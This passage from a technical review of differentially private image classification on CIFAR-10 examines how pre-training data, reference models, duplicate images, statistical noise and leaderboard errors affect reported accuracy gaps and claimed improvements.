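| De and colleagues, all layers | ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 |
| Mehta and colleagues | ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
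| Bu and colleagues | ImageNet | Large ViT | 96.7 | – | – | – |
| Hudişteanu and colleagues | ImageNet | DeiT-Base | – | – | – | 97.1 |
| Mehta and colleagues | JFT | ViT-G/16 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Panda and colleagues | ImageNet | BEiTv2 | 99.0 | – | – | – |

(The detailed table in De and colleagues' paper gives 94.8% at ε = 1 and 96.6% at ε = 8.)

The choice of public data and network changes accuracy much more than ε does. Raising ε from 1 to 8 increases the ViT-G/16's accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, or four test images. The 2,000 public CIFAR-10 images improve accuracy much less than ImageNet does. At ε = 1, they give about the same accuracy as DP-RandP's computer-generated patterns.

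A label such as "ImageNet" can also leave out part of the public data. The standard version of BEiTv2 is trained to reproduce features computed by CLIP, which was itself trained on 400 million captioned web images, so those images contribute indirectly to the 99.0%.

When the public images come from the private dataset, the privacy guarantee covers only the remaining images. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) splits CIFAR-10's training set at random into two halves, trains a ResNet-18 on one half without privacy, and fine-tunes it on the other with DP-SGD. The ε applies only to the 25,000 images in the second half. Before any private training, the network may already be more accurate than the best private models trained from scratch, so a paper that uses this setup should report that starting accuracy.

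### The reference needs the same pre-training

Measuring the accuracy lost to privacy requires a non-private classifier that starts from the same pre-trained weights as the private one and trains on the same private images. The non-private classifier should have its own learning rate and update whichever weights work best for it.

Hudişteanu and colleagues give the figures needed to do this for DeiT-Tiny at ε = 8. They compare their optimiser with SPARTA and with DP-BiTFiT, which updates only the bias terms (the constants that a network adds at each layer). The same pre-trained model reaches 97.20% accuracy when fine-tuned without privacy. The last column instead uses an ordinary WRN-16-4 trained from scratch, which reaches about 94%.

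| Method | Private accuracy | Gap, same pre-training | Gap, from-scratch reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPARTA | 93.75% | 3.45 points | about 0.3 points |
| DP-MicroAdam | 92.51% | 4.69 points | about 1.5 points |
| DP-BiTFiT | 92.27% | 4.93 points | about 1.7 points |

Compared with the from-scratch reference, SPARTA appears to have almost eliminated the accuracy loss, but it still makes 2.2 times as many mistakes as the same model without privacy. For DeiT-Base, a larger version of that model, the from-scratch reference wrongly suggests that privacy improved accuracy, because the private model's 97.14% is 3.1 points above the WRN-16-4. The same pre-trained model without privacy reaches 98.53%, so the actual loss is 1.4 points.

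A DeiT-Tiny trained from scratch would be no better as a reference, even though its architecture matches the private model's. Vision transformers usually need far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to train well, so the private model might beat it easily.

Pre-training also helps non-private convolutional networks, but much less than it helps private ones. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) trained 16 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 both from scratch and after ImageNet pre-training. Pre-training raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.3 points. Comparing a pre-trained private model with a non-private model trained from scratch would therefore understate the accuracy loss from privacy by about that much, which is most of the loss in many of these comparisons.

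The DeiT references have a small problem of their own. Hudişteanu and colleagues' non-private accuracies on CIFAR-100 match those in the SPARTA paper to the hundredth of a point, so they probably copied them, and the 97.20% may have the same origin. In that case the reference comes from another team's recipe, and part of DP-MicroAdam's 4.69-point gap may come from differences in fine-tuning. (Their citation for SPARTA also points to the wrong paper, one about spiking neural networks that uses the same name.)

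De and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results don't include a non-private model with the same pre-training for comparison. The best of Kornblith, Shlens and Le's non-private networks reached 98.0%, which suggests that the gap for the 96.7% model is about 1.3 points. The gap could be smaller, because those networks used larger versions of the images.

De and colleagues report non-private reference results for Places-365, a dataset of scene photographs, and these show why the reference model should be trained with every weight updated. At ε = 8, updating only the last layer gave 54.4% accuracy with privacy and 54.5% without, a gap of 0.1 points. Updating all layers gave 55.1% and 57.0%, a gap of 1.9 points. Reporting only the last-layer comparison would hide nearly all of the accuracy lost to privacy, because updating only the last layer lowers the accuracy of the non-private model more than that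 of the private one.

### Accuracy without any private images

Some pre-trained models can classify CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each of the ten classes, such as "a photo of a frog", and choosing the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) point out in *Position* that CLIP reaches 96.2% accuracy this way.

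A zero-shot classifier satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0 for the CIFAR-10 training set, because it never uses those images. This holds only if nobody chose the model or the wording of its text prompts by testing them on the training images.

A differentially private classifier that can use any public data should beat the best zero-shot accuracy. Otherwise, the developer has used privacy budget to get a worse classifier. The ImageNet-pretrained WRN-28-10 scores below CLIP's zero-shot accuracy of 96.2% at ε = 1, 2 and 4, and beats it by only half a percentage point at ε = 8.

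That comparison is an unfair test of De and colleagues' method, because CLIP learned from about 300 times as many images. When the rules fix the public dataset, the right baseline is the best classifier one can build from that dataset alone. For an ImageNet model, this could mean grouping its existing outputs into CIFAR-10's classes, so that "airliner" counts as an airplane.

With this baseline, one can also calculate how much of the private images' value the private model captures. If A₀ is the accuracy without private images, the share is

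(A_priv − A₀) / (A_ref − A₀).

If fine-tuning CLIP gave hypothetical accuracies of 97.2% with privacy and 98.2% without, the gap would be only one point. But non-private fine-tuning would have added two points to CLIP's starting accuracy of 96.2%, and private fine-tuning would have added only half as much.

Mokhtari and colleagues recommend tracking zero-shot results because otherwise someone could announce a record at ε > 0 that a model with ε = 0 has already beaten. CLIP's 96.2% dates from 2021, and newer models may score higher. Mokhtari and colleagues report 99.75% for one of them, but that figure is probably not an accuracy (see the section on leaderboards).

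Private training can still be necessary when a zero-shot score is high. Mokhtari and colleagues point out that legal, ethical or computational reasons may rule out using large uncurated web datasets in a real application.

### Copies of CIFAR-10 images in the public data

CIFAR-10's images came from the web, so a larger web collection may contain some of the same photographs. Copies of test images in the public data can inflate accuracy, just as near-duplicates within CIFAR-10 can.

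*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) measured the CIFAR-10 accuracy of large networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 without differential privacy. The networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k (a larger version of ImageNet) or JFT-300M (a version of JFT with 300 million images).

| Pre-training data | Near-copies of test images | Accuracy on all test images | Accuracy without the copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
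| ImageNet | 82 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet-21k | 687 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| JFT-300M | 435 | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The effect is at most about 0.1 points, because the models would have classified nearly all of those images correctly anyway. Kornblith, Shlens and Le found a similarly small effect when they removed 137 test images that their detector had flagged as copies of ImageNet training images. Their best network had labelled 136 of the 137 correctly, and its accuracy fell from 98.04% to 98.02% without them.

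The two counts for ImageNet, 82 and 137, differ because they depend on the detector. Kornblith, Shlens and Le set their detector to miss very few copies, so it also raises some false alarms. Counts of duplicates within CIFAR-10 vary in the same way. Barz and Denzler found 3.3%, but another group had estimated 8%.

The evidence for CLIP is less direct. Its developers checked for overlap between its training data and 35 datasets and found a median of 2.2%, which rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024), citing their analysis, reports that the overlap with CIFAR-100 was 5% and improved CLIP's score. But CLIP's developers had noticed that many of the apparent copies were false matches, since small birds and planes look alike at such low resolution. A duplicate detector would probably have the same difficulty with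 CIFAR-10.

Copies of CIFAR-10 images in the pre-training data affect the gap even less than they affect accuracy if the private model and its reference share the same pre-training, because both models benefit. If the reference is trained from scratch, only the private model benefits, so the copies make the gap look smaller.

Copies of the private training images in the public data are a more serious problem, because they undermine the privacy protection. Kornblith, Shlens and Le found up to 703 CIFAR-10 training images in ImageNet, or 1.4% of the training set. If ImageNet is the public data, the network learns from those photographs without clipping or noise before private training begins. The guarantee for the fine-tuning data still holds formally, but it gives the subjects of the copied photographs almost no protection.

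Removing such copies beforehand requires comparing the public data with both the private training set and the test set. De and colleagues first removed only copies of ImageNet's validation images from JFT-300M, and had to repeat their ImageNet experiments after removing copies of the training images too. Several results then improved, which they attribute to low-quality images being removed along with the copies. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) used a larger version of JFT, with about 3 billion images, and reports removing 927,000 near-copies of the training and test images in its evaluation datasets.

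### Is it still private learning?

Tramèr and colleagues object to calling these models private when the public data comes from the web. People may have posted a photograph for one purpose without agreeing to any other, or someone else may have posted a photograph of them without their knowledge. ImageNet contains nudity and pictures of children.

Tramèr and colleagues' clearest example is GPT-2, which can complete the phone number of a real person, Peter W., who had put it in a document years earlier. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on customers' messages with ε = 0.1 and truthfully advertise differential privacy, and the model could still reveal his number. They fear that such cases would make people distrust differential privacy even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

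One could object that the harm came from publishing the number, not from training on it. They reply that a model can spread information far beyond its original context, much as a person who compiles and posts someone's scattered details does harm even if each was already public.

High accuracy does not resolve this objection, and De and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive pre-training data may create additional privacy risks. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing data that others can inspect. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) pre-trained the same architecture on either JFT or the public ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned it on Places-365 at ε = 8. Accuracy was 58.2% with JFT and 56.6% with ImageNet-21K, so avoiding the unreleased dataset lowered it by 1.6 percentage points. But the people in a public dataset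 may not have consented to its use. Tramèr and colleagues would prefer carefully curated data or data collected with explicit consent, though they leave open whether it would work as well.

They also worry that the most accurate models are too large to run on a user's own device, so users would have to send their private images to a company's servers. This matters less for a task as easy as CIFAR-10. DeiT-Tiny has only about 5 million weights and reaches 93.75% accuracy, 3.4 points below DeiT-Base.

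Their objection to CIFAR-10 as a benchmark is the most relevant to the gap. They say that every CIFAR-10 class also appears in ImageNet. (The usual 1,000-class version has no deer class, but the overlap is still close because it includes similar animals such as impalas and gazelles.) Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 may therefore teach the network little more than how to recognise familiar objects at low resolution, so a higher score could reflect better pre-training rather than better private learning.

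De and colleagues' own results support this concern. Their WRN-28-10 was more accurate than their WRN-40-4 both on the shrunken ImageNet images (62.4% against 57.4%) and, after private fine-tuning, on CIFAR-10 (96.7% against 95.6% at ε = 8). They saw the same pattern in all their fine-tuning experiments.

Pre-training also works when the private images look very different from the public ones. Berrada and colleagues pre-trained a network on ImageNet-21K and privately fine-tuned it on CheXpert, a set of about 224,000 chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The private model's AUC was 89.24% at ε = 8 and 86.34% at ε = 1, compared with 89.97% for the same pre-trained network without privacy. The best non-private result, from an ensemble of models, was 93.0%.

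Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that pre-training can transfer to specialised images, but note that the experiment lacks a private model trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how much the pre-training helped. Mokhtari and colleagues have since trained a ScatterNet on CheXpert without public data and got 78.2% at ε = 1 and 79.7% at ε = 8. This is 8 to 10 points below Berrada and colleagues' results, but the networks and tuning also differ. When Mokhtari and colleagues compared linear classifiers on CheXpert at ε = 1, ScatterNet features did better than pre-trained ones. So pre-training probably can help a lot on X-rays, but the benefit depends on the network and on how much of it DP-SGD updates.

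A CIFAR-10 result that uses pre-training is a fair estimate of what someone with closely related public images could achieve. It is weak evidence for a new private training method unless the methods compared start from the same pre-trained network. For example, SPARTA and DP-MicroAdam both start from a DeiT-Tiny pre-trained on ImageNet, so SPARTA's 1.2-point lead can reflect the private methods and their tuning. Mehta and colleagues' ViT-G/16 and De and colleagues' WRN-28-10 differ in network, public data and private training recipe, so the ViT-G/16's lead combines the effects of all three.

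## Testing whether a reported improvement is real

Many papers on private training claim improvements of about one percentage point on CIFAR-10, but chance can produce differences that small. Larger improvements can also be misleading if the older method used for comparison was poorly trained. Anyone deciding whether one private method beats another should check that the difference exceeds the random error and that the baseline matches the best accuracy reported for it in earlier work.

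### Random error in a single accuracy

The 10,000 test images are a sample of all the images a classifier might have to label. The standard error from this sampling is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n test images. At 81.4% accuracy, it is √(0.814 × 0.186 / 10,000), or 0.39 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 80.6% to 82.2%.

Accuracy also varies between training runs because the starting weights, batches and privacy noise differ. De and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points over five runs. Adding the squares of this deviation and the sampling error from the finite test set, then taking the square root, gives a single run at 81.4% accuracy a standard error of 0.44 to 0.89 points. Averaging several runs reduces the error from training but not from sampling, because every run uses the same test images.

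Bao and Bindschaedler measured how much results vary between training runs by repeating CIFAR-10 runs with 500 random seeds at each privacy level. They did this for a WRN-16-4 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer.

| Model | ε | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-16-4, from scratch | non-private | 77.56% | 0.68 | 76.03–79.64% |
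| | 1 | 42.45% | 0.81 | 40.20–45.69% |
| | 8 | 66.56% | 0.93 | 64.13–68.61% |
| Transformer, fine-tuned | non-private | 98.32% | 0.02 | 98.17–98.33% |
| | 1 | 97.83% | 0.09 | 97.45–98.06% |
| | 8 | 98.01% | 0.05 | 97.86–98.14% |

The average gap for the WRN-16-4 at ε = 8 is 11.0 points. Training just one model of each kind could have given a gap anywhere from 7.4 to 15.5 points, depending only on the seeds. These runs used a weak recipe, since an ordinary WRN-16-4 reaches about 94%. Results may vary less with a better recipe, as De and colleagues found when they added parameter averaging.

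On confidential data, repeating a run and publishing the results uses more of the privacy budget. In *Recycling Scraps*, Shejwalkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using the last few saved models of a single run to estimate the variation due to privacy noise. They describe the estimate as a reasonable lower bound, so it can show that an improvement is too small to trust but can't confirm that an improvement is real.

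### An interval for the gap

If two models were tested on separate sets of images, the squared standard error of the accuracy gap would be the sum of the two models' squared standard errors. The WRN-16-4 at ε = 8 (79.5%) and its clipped, noise-free reference (88.9%) have standard errors of 0.40 and 0.31 points, so the gap would have a standard error of 0.51 points and a 95% interval of 9.4 ± 1.0 points.

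Testing both models on the same images is more precise, because an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Only the images that exactly one model labels correctly affect the gap. Let b be the share that only the reference gets right and c the share that only the private model gets right. Then

gap = b − c, with standard error √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Suppose b is 12.4% and c is 3.0%, which are invented values consistent with the two accuracies. The standard error falls to 0.38 points, and the interval narrows to 9.4 ± 0.7 points. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, b + c would be 27% and the formula would give the earlier standard error of 0.51 points.

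This calculation needs each model's prediction for every test image. Without them, a reader can use the formula for separate test sets, which is normally a little too cautious.

Neither interval includes variation between training runs. Including it adds s²/R to the squared standard error for each model, where s is the standard deviation between runs and R is the number of runs. With five runs of each model and s = 0.7 points for both, the interval widens from ± 0.7 to ± 1.1, and this variation accounts for more than half of the squared standard error.

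Checking whether the accuracy gap has narrowed is simpler when both private models are measured against the same non-private model. The non-private model's error cancels out, so we only need to compare the two private models.

### From 81.4% to 82.5%

At ε = 8, Klause and colleagues report 82.5% accuracy, 1.1 points above De and colleagues' 81.4%. The standard error of this difference, due to the sampling of test images, would be 0.54 points if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. If one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of the images, which is only a guess, the standard error is 0.39 points.

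De and colleagues' figure is the median of five runs, but according to Bao and Bindschaedler, Klause and colleagues reported a single run. One run can't show how much results vary between runs, so the calculation uses De and colleagues' range for that variation. The 95% interval for the improvement is 0.2 to 2.0 points if the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 points, and −0.8 to 3.0 points if it is 0.8. The improvement is therefore probably real if the newer network's accuracy varies very little between runs, but otherwise it could easily be luck.

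Even if the improvement is real, scale normalisation, the new component, may not have caused it, because the two networks differ in other ways. Bao and Bindschaedler tested the component directly by adding it to a WRN-16-4. They tried four orders of the normalisation and activation layers, each with and without De and colleagues' augmentation. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.7 points in six of the eight comparisons. It rose by 0.09 points in one and by 1.0 point in the other, where the standard deviations over three runs were 0.5 and 1.2. It seems reasonable to treat 81.4% and 82.5% as a tie.

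### Eleven methods tested again

That experiment was part of a larger replication study. Bao and Bindschaedler searched the literature from 2020 onwards for image-classification papers that use DP-SGD and explicitly claim state-of-the-art results. They chose 11 whose methods were new, promising, and either easy to implement or available as code. These papers aren't a random sample of the field, and papers that claim records are more likely than others to have benefited from a lucky run.

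By default, they trained a WRN-16-4 in PyTorch with Opacus, at ε = 8 and δ = 10^-5, and ran it three times. They mention nine datasets but list ten: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), EuroSAT (satellite images), ISIC 2018 (skin lesions), PathMNIST (tissue samples), Caltech 256, SUN397 (scenes) and Oxford Pet. For fine-tuning, they mostly used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

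They judged improvements with a paired t-test and Cohen's d. The t-test takes the difference in accuracy within each pair of runs and computes

t = (mean difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

for n pairs. A large t means that chance would rarely produce such a consistent difference. Cohen's d divides the difference between the two methods' average accuracies by their typical standard deviation between runs. It measures how large the improvement is compared with the noise, but not how useful it is. When runs vary by only 0.05 points, as in the transformer's fine-tuning at ε = 8, a gain of 20 test images has a d of 4.

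Bao and Bindschaedler give a rule of thumb that an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement requires 16/d² runs, where d is the improvement divided by the standard deviation. An improvement of 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.7 would need about 31 runs, and three runs are enough to detect only very large improvements.

Pairing runs helps when something makes both accuracies in a pair rise and fall together, such as the difficulty of the dataset. It helps less when the pairs are repeated runs on one dataset, because two runs with independent privacy noise have little in common. With three runs per method, pairing also raises the two-sided 5% threshold for t from 2.78 to 4.30.

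The t-test doesn't prevent cherry-picking either. In a simulation, Bao and Bindschaedler drew ten runs of a single fine-tuning method, presented the best three as a "new method", and compared them with three random runs as the "baseline". At ε = 8, the "new method" counted as an improvement under the t-test in 153 of 1,000 trials, compared with about 50 expected from honest sampling. Under a common rule of thumb, which requires the two averages to differ by more than the sum of their standard deviations, it counted as an improvement in 357.

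Choosing a seed by its accuracy is a privacy problem as well as a statistical one. The guarantee relies on the noise being unpredictable, so an attacker who knows the seed, or how somebody selected it, has an advantage that ε doesn't account for.

Bao and Bindschaedler report that their results were consistent with all 11 papers in the original settings, but that only seven methods fully delivered their improvements in other settings. The table gives their main results, with their verdict in the last column.

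| Method | Result in the replication | Held up? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large batches with high noise (Dörmann and colleagues) | 68.9% at ε = 7.42, against 70.1% in the original paper | Yes |
| Normalisation after activation (Sander and colleagues) | 7 to 10 points above the usual order, from ε = 0.1 to 8 | Yes |
| Averaging augmented copies (De and colleagues) | Gains of 6.1 points at ε = 8, 3.3 at ε = 1 and 0.2 at ε = 0.1 | Yes |
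| DP-Mix, which blends augmented copies | 0.7 to 1.7 points above plain averaging at ε = 8, in the two best layer orders | Yes |
| ScatterNet (Tramèr and Boneh) | 4.1 points ahead of De and colleagues' method at ε = 1, 6.3 behind at ε = 8 | Yes |
| DP-RandP (Tang and colleagues) | 72.5% at ε = 1, against 72.3% in the original paper | Yes |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 0.03 points above fine-tuning every weight on CIFAR-10 | Yes |
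| Scale normalisation (Klause and colleagues) | Lower accuracy in six of eight comparisons | No |
| Mixed ghost clipping | No clear difference on one transformer, 2.3 points worse on another | No |
| Automatic clipping | Within 0.1 points of ordinary clipping on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | No |
| Fine-tuning the first and last layers | 2.4 points below fine-tuning every weight on CIFAR-10 | No |

The count of seven is debatable. Sparse fine-tuning updates the last layer, the normalisation layers and 1% of the convolutional weights. On CIFAR-10, it classified three more test images correctly (p = 0.67), which is no better evidence of an improvement than the results for automatic clipping (p = 0.71 and 0.75). On Caltech 256, it reached 42.6%, compared with 80.7% for updating only the last layer. DP-Mix passed more convincingly, but Bao is also its first author, so an outside replication would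 be useful.

Two of the four failures are weak evidence against the methods themselves. Mixed ghost clipping computes the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient. In principle, this should not change accuracy, so the 2.3-point drop probably comes from some other difference between the two programs. Automatic clipping was meant partly to remove the need to tune the clipping norm, and it does that without losing accuracy.

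Bao and Bindschaedler trace the failures to how the original papers tested their methods. The papers on scale normalisation and on first-and-last-layer fine-tuning each reported a single run and released no code. The ghost clipping paper used only pretrained models and had no ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time), so nobody could tell whether the clipping or the pretrained model produced the accuracy. Automatic clipping's reported improvement wasn't statistically significant.

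One proposed checklist for future papers has ten items. Five concern whether a result generalises to different training settings, datasets, architectures and privacy levels, and to use in combination with other techniques. The other five concern reliability: public code, several runs, a statistically significant improvement, an account of the hyperparameter search, and ablations.

Testing improvements together matters because their separate gains often don't add up. Changing the layer order raised accuracy by 2.4 points over Bao and Bindschaedler's baseline, and augmentation raised it by 6.1 points, but the two together raised it by only 6.4 points.

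### What DPMLBench adds

Wei and colleagues found a similar conflict in DPMLBench. Tanh activation and group normalisation each reduced the accuracy loss from DP-SGD, but combining them had a negative effect.

Their design differs from a replication. They ran 12 algorithms on the same four architectures (ResNet-20, VGG16, an Inception network and a simple convolutional network) and four datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN). The algorithms cover every stage of training:

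- Data preparation: ScatterNet features and two generators of private synthetic data.
- Model design: tanh activations and a modified loss function.
- Training: plain DP-SGD, two methods that compress the gradients or weights, and two that adapt the noise or the clipping.
- Ensembles: two methods that use the private images only to label public ones.

Wei and colleagues also attacked every model with membership inference, with and without access to its weights. The synthetic-data and ensemble methods resisted these attacks best. Methods that protect only the labels lost less accuracy than the others but were more vulnerable. Compressing the gradients or weights helped large networks but could reduce accuracy at large ε. The ScatterNet's advantage similarly disappears as ε grows.

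The benchmark is more useful for finding such patterns than for ranking methods, because three of its 12 algorithms need auxiliary data that the others don't use, it omits De and colleagues' recipe, and each model trained on only some of the images.

### A large gain over a weak baseline

Bao and Bindschaedler's checklist has no item for the strength of the baseline, which can matter more than everything on the list. Reimplementing an old method can lower its accuracy. Bao and Bindschaedler report that the accuracy of De and colleagues' recipe typically differs by 1 to 2 percentage points between the original code and the PyTorch version. When they ran the recipe themselves, they got 77.8%, compared with the published 79.5%.

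The size of a small improvement can depend heavily on the baseline used. Shejwalkar and colleagues reached 57.51% accuracy at ε = 1 by repeatedly averaging recent versions of the model and continuing to train from the average. They report a 2.7% relative gain over DP-SGD, which implies a baseline of about 56.0% and an improvement of 1.5 percentage points. The improvement is 0.7 points when measured against the 56.8% that De and colleagues published for the WRN-16-4.

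*When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (Zhang, June 2026) shows a much larger effect. It introduces TP-TopK, which tries to find the weights that matter most and stops adding noise to the rest. TP-TopK first runs a short warm-up with ordinary DP-SGD and scores each weight by its average squared noisy gradient minus the known noise variance. In the main phase, it updates only the highest-scoring weights. Choosing the weights this way is post-processing, so it doesn't increase ε.

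Zhang compared TP-TopK with DP-SGD and with a version that picks the same number of weights at random, running each method with three seeds. The last column adds the better of De and colleagues' two Wide-ResNets at each ε.

| ε | DP-SGD (Zhang) | Random weights | TP-TopK | DP-SGD (De and colleagues, 2022) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.2% | 63.2% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
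| 8 | 68.5% | 72.3% | 72.8% | 81.4% |

At ε = 8, TP-TopK is 4.4 points above its own baseline but 8.6 points below what DP-SGD had achieved four years earlier. The 8.6-point gap probably comes from differences in the network and training recipe. Zhang doesn't name the CIFAR-10 architecture or describe augmentation like De and colleagues'. Privacy accounting can't explain the gap, because both papers use δ = 10^-5 and a different accountant would change accuracy by a point or two at most.

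The comparison within the paper is better controlled, since all the methods share an architecture, a training budget and a privacy budget. But choosing the weights at random produces nearly nine-tenths of the gain over DP-SGD. Learned selection adds another 1.2 points at ε = 1, 1.4 at ε = 3 and 0.5 at ε = 8. With three runs per method, the first two differences are significant at the 5% level in an unpaired t-test (t = 3.0 and 4.3), and the third isn't (t = 1.7). This pattern contradicts Zhang's statement that the advantage of learned selection narrows at ε = 1.

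Using identical settings for DP-SGD and TP-TopK may also have lowered DP-SGD's accuracy. TP-TopK updates fewer weights, which means less total noise, so it can probably tolerate a higher learning rate than DP-SGD. Zhang does not describe tuning each method separately.

Zhang's table of results from other papers needs careful reading, even though Zhang clearly warns that it is "contextual rather than controlled". According to the caption, entries not marked as Zhang's come from the original papers, but the rows for DP-SGD and random selection match Zhang's own measurements to the last digit. The table also omits De and colleagues' accuracies, although Zhang cites their paper elsewhere.

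At ε = 1, TP-TopK reaches 64.4% accuracy, about a point above the best sharpness-aware result, 63.3%, and well above De and colleagues' 56.8%. Adding TP-TopK's selection step to De and colleagues' recipe would show whether the step also helps a strong baseline.

### Conflicting figures in the FIBER paper

A paper from May 2026 reports even higher accuracy from a small network. Dm, Do and colleagues (2026), in *FIBER*, build on the Adam optimiser. FIBER smooths the noisy gradients over time, then subtracts the remaining noise from Adam's estimate of each weight's typical gradient size. The smoothing has one setting, ω, and leaves a fraction

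A = (2 − ω)/(4 − 3ω)

of the noise variance. At the recommended ω = 0.9, A is 0.85, so smoothing removes only 15% of the variance, and the correction subtracts the other 85% from the estimate.

The FIBER paper trains CNN5, a convolutional network with about 1.2 million weights, on CIFAR-10. It compares FIBER with a private version of Adam and with DiSK, an earlier optimiser that smooths gradients more simply. The paper reports three different accuracies for FIBER at ε = 8.

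| Experiment at ε = 8 | Private Adam | DiSK | FIBER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of computing costs | 64.30% | 69.50% | 76.75% |
| Smoothing alone, without the noise correction | – | 74.90% | 73.19% |
| Average of five seeds | – | – | 80.25% |

The middle row can differ because it leaves out part of the method. The other two rows should agree, but a run at 76.75% can't be one of five runs that average 80.25% with a standard deviation of 0.19. The 76.75% figure also fits the other results better. In the five-seed table, the three doublings of ε from 0.5 to 4 raise accuracy by 4.0, 3.2 and 1.9 points. The last doubling, to 8, raises it by 4.4 points, but would raise it by only 0.9 if the accuracy there were 76.75%. The confidence interval printed beside 80.25% is also narrower than its standard deviation implies, although the intervals at the smaller budgets are correct.

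DiSK's accuracy also varies between experiments. FIBER leads DiSK by 7.3 points in the cost comparison, but by only 1.9 points using DiSK's better result from the other experiment.

Dm and colleagues don't report CNN5's accuracy without privacy, so a reader can't compute the gap. The closest comparison is Tramèr and Boneh's small end-to-end network, which reached 80.0% without privacy and could probably have done better with regularisation. Against that figure, FIBER's gap would be about 3 points at 76.75% and about zero at 80.25%. Tramèr and Boneh's own network had a gap of 20.8 points at ε = 3. Eliminating nearly all the accuracy loss would be an extraordinary result for an optimiser, but the comparison doesn't prove an error because the architectures may differ.

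FIBER's MNIST results are another reason for caution. It averages 93.0% at ε = 8, while plain DP-SGD reaches 98.6% in Zhang's experiments. A method that nearly closes the gap on CIFAR-10 shouldn't trail plain DP-SGD by more than 5 points on a much easier task.

Dm and colleagues also chose their settings on the test images, with 100 trials per method, which might add up to a point to each accuracy. Their private Adam baseline is 17 points below De and colleagues' 81.4%. Their summary table gives 67.2% from 2020 as the previous best at ε = 2, although DP-RandP had reached 77.3% in 2023. (That is defensible only if synthetic pretraining doesn't count as training from scratch.)

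FIBER reaches about 70.8% accuracy at ε = 1, where the cost comparison and the five-seed average do agree. If that figure is confirmed, it would be the best result from random starting weights by more than 6 points, and within 2 points of DP-RandP. Training CNN5 without privacy and rerunning FIBER with settings chosen on held-out training images would help show whether the improvement is real, and neither experiment needs much compute.

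## Reading leaderboards and applying CIFAR-10 results to other images

In January 2026, the public leaderboard for private image classification listed 56.8% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy from scratch at ε = 1, although a ScatterNet had reached 60.3% in 2020 and DP-RandP had reached 72.3% in 2023. Subtracting the leaderboard's figure from the 94% accuracy of a non-private WRN-16-4 gives a gap of about 37 points, while subtracting DP-RandP's gives about 22.

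Mokhtari and colleagues created the leaderboard to go with their proposed benchmark. The benchmark's rules address many of the comparison problems described in earlier sections, but not all entries follow them.

### The rules and what they leave open

| Rule | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8 | Nobody can rank 90% at one ε against 95% at another | Most older papers used other values, such as 2, 4 and 6 |
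| Set δ to the largest power of ten that is at most 1/n | A looser δ makes ε look smaller | Some older results used 1/n itself |
| Separate results by public data: none, ImageNet, DataComp (captioned web images) or anything else | Public images can add more accuracy than a better private method | A model can learn from other images indirectly, as BEiTv2 did through CLIP |
| Name the privacy accountant | A looser accountant reports a larger ε for the same run | Recomputing ε also takes the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps |
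| Have somebody else verify the result | A privacy proof or its code can contain an error | Somebody has to volunteer to do the checking |

Verification matters more here than on an ordinary leaderboard because no test of the finished model can confirm its ε, whereas anyone can confirm its accuracy by running it on the test images. If nobody checked the privacy proofs, the 82.96% that Rao and colleagues reported at ε = 1 would rank first in the from-scratch table.

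The rules don't specify a non-private reference, and the leaderboard has no column for one, so readers can use it to rank private models but not to compute an accuracy gap. It also has no columns for the definition of neighbouring datasets, the privacy loss from tuning, or whether the guarantee covers the labels.

Many leaderboard entries predate the rules. Four of the 11 private CIFAR-10 entries are at ε = 2 or 4, and none is at ε = 5. The leaderboard lists the ScatterNet only at ε = 3 and De and colleagues' from-scratch networks only at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, so it never shows them at the same ε, although both papers reported results at ε = 1, 2 and 3.

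The δ values vary too. For the CheXpert chest X-rays, the rule gives δ = 10^-6, but the entries from Berrada and colleagues use about 4.5 × 10^-6. The stricter δ would raise their ε from 8 to about 8.4, according to the approximation in the section on tuning. Switching accountants can change ε by more than that.

### Errors in the entries

Volunteers add results to the leaderboard through its GitHub page, so a method may be missing only because nobody has submitted it. DP-RandP's absence is still surprising, because Mokhtari and colleagues call it the state of the art in their own paper. At ε = 8, the leaderboard's best from-scratch accuracy is 81.4%, about 4 points below DP-RandP's. The ImageNet table also omits a better result. Its only from-scratch entry is De and colleagues' 32.4%, but Sander and colleagues reached 39.2% in 2022.

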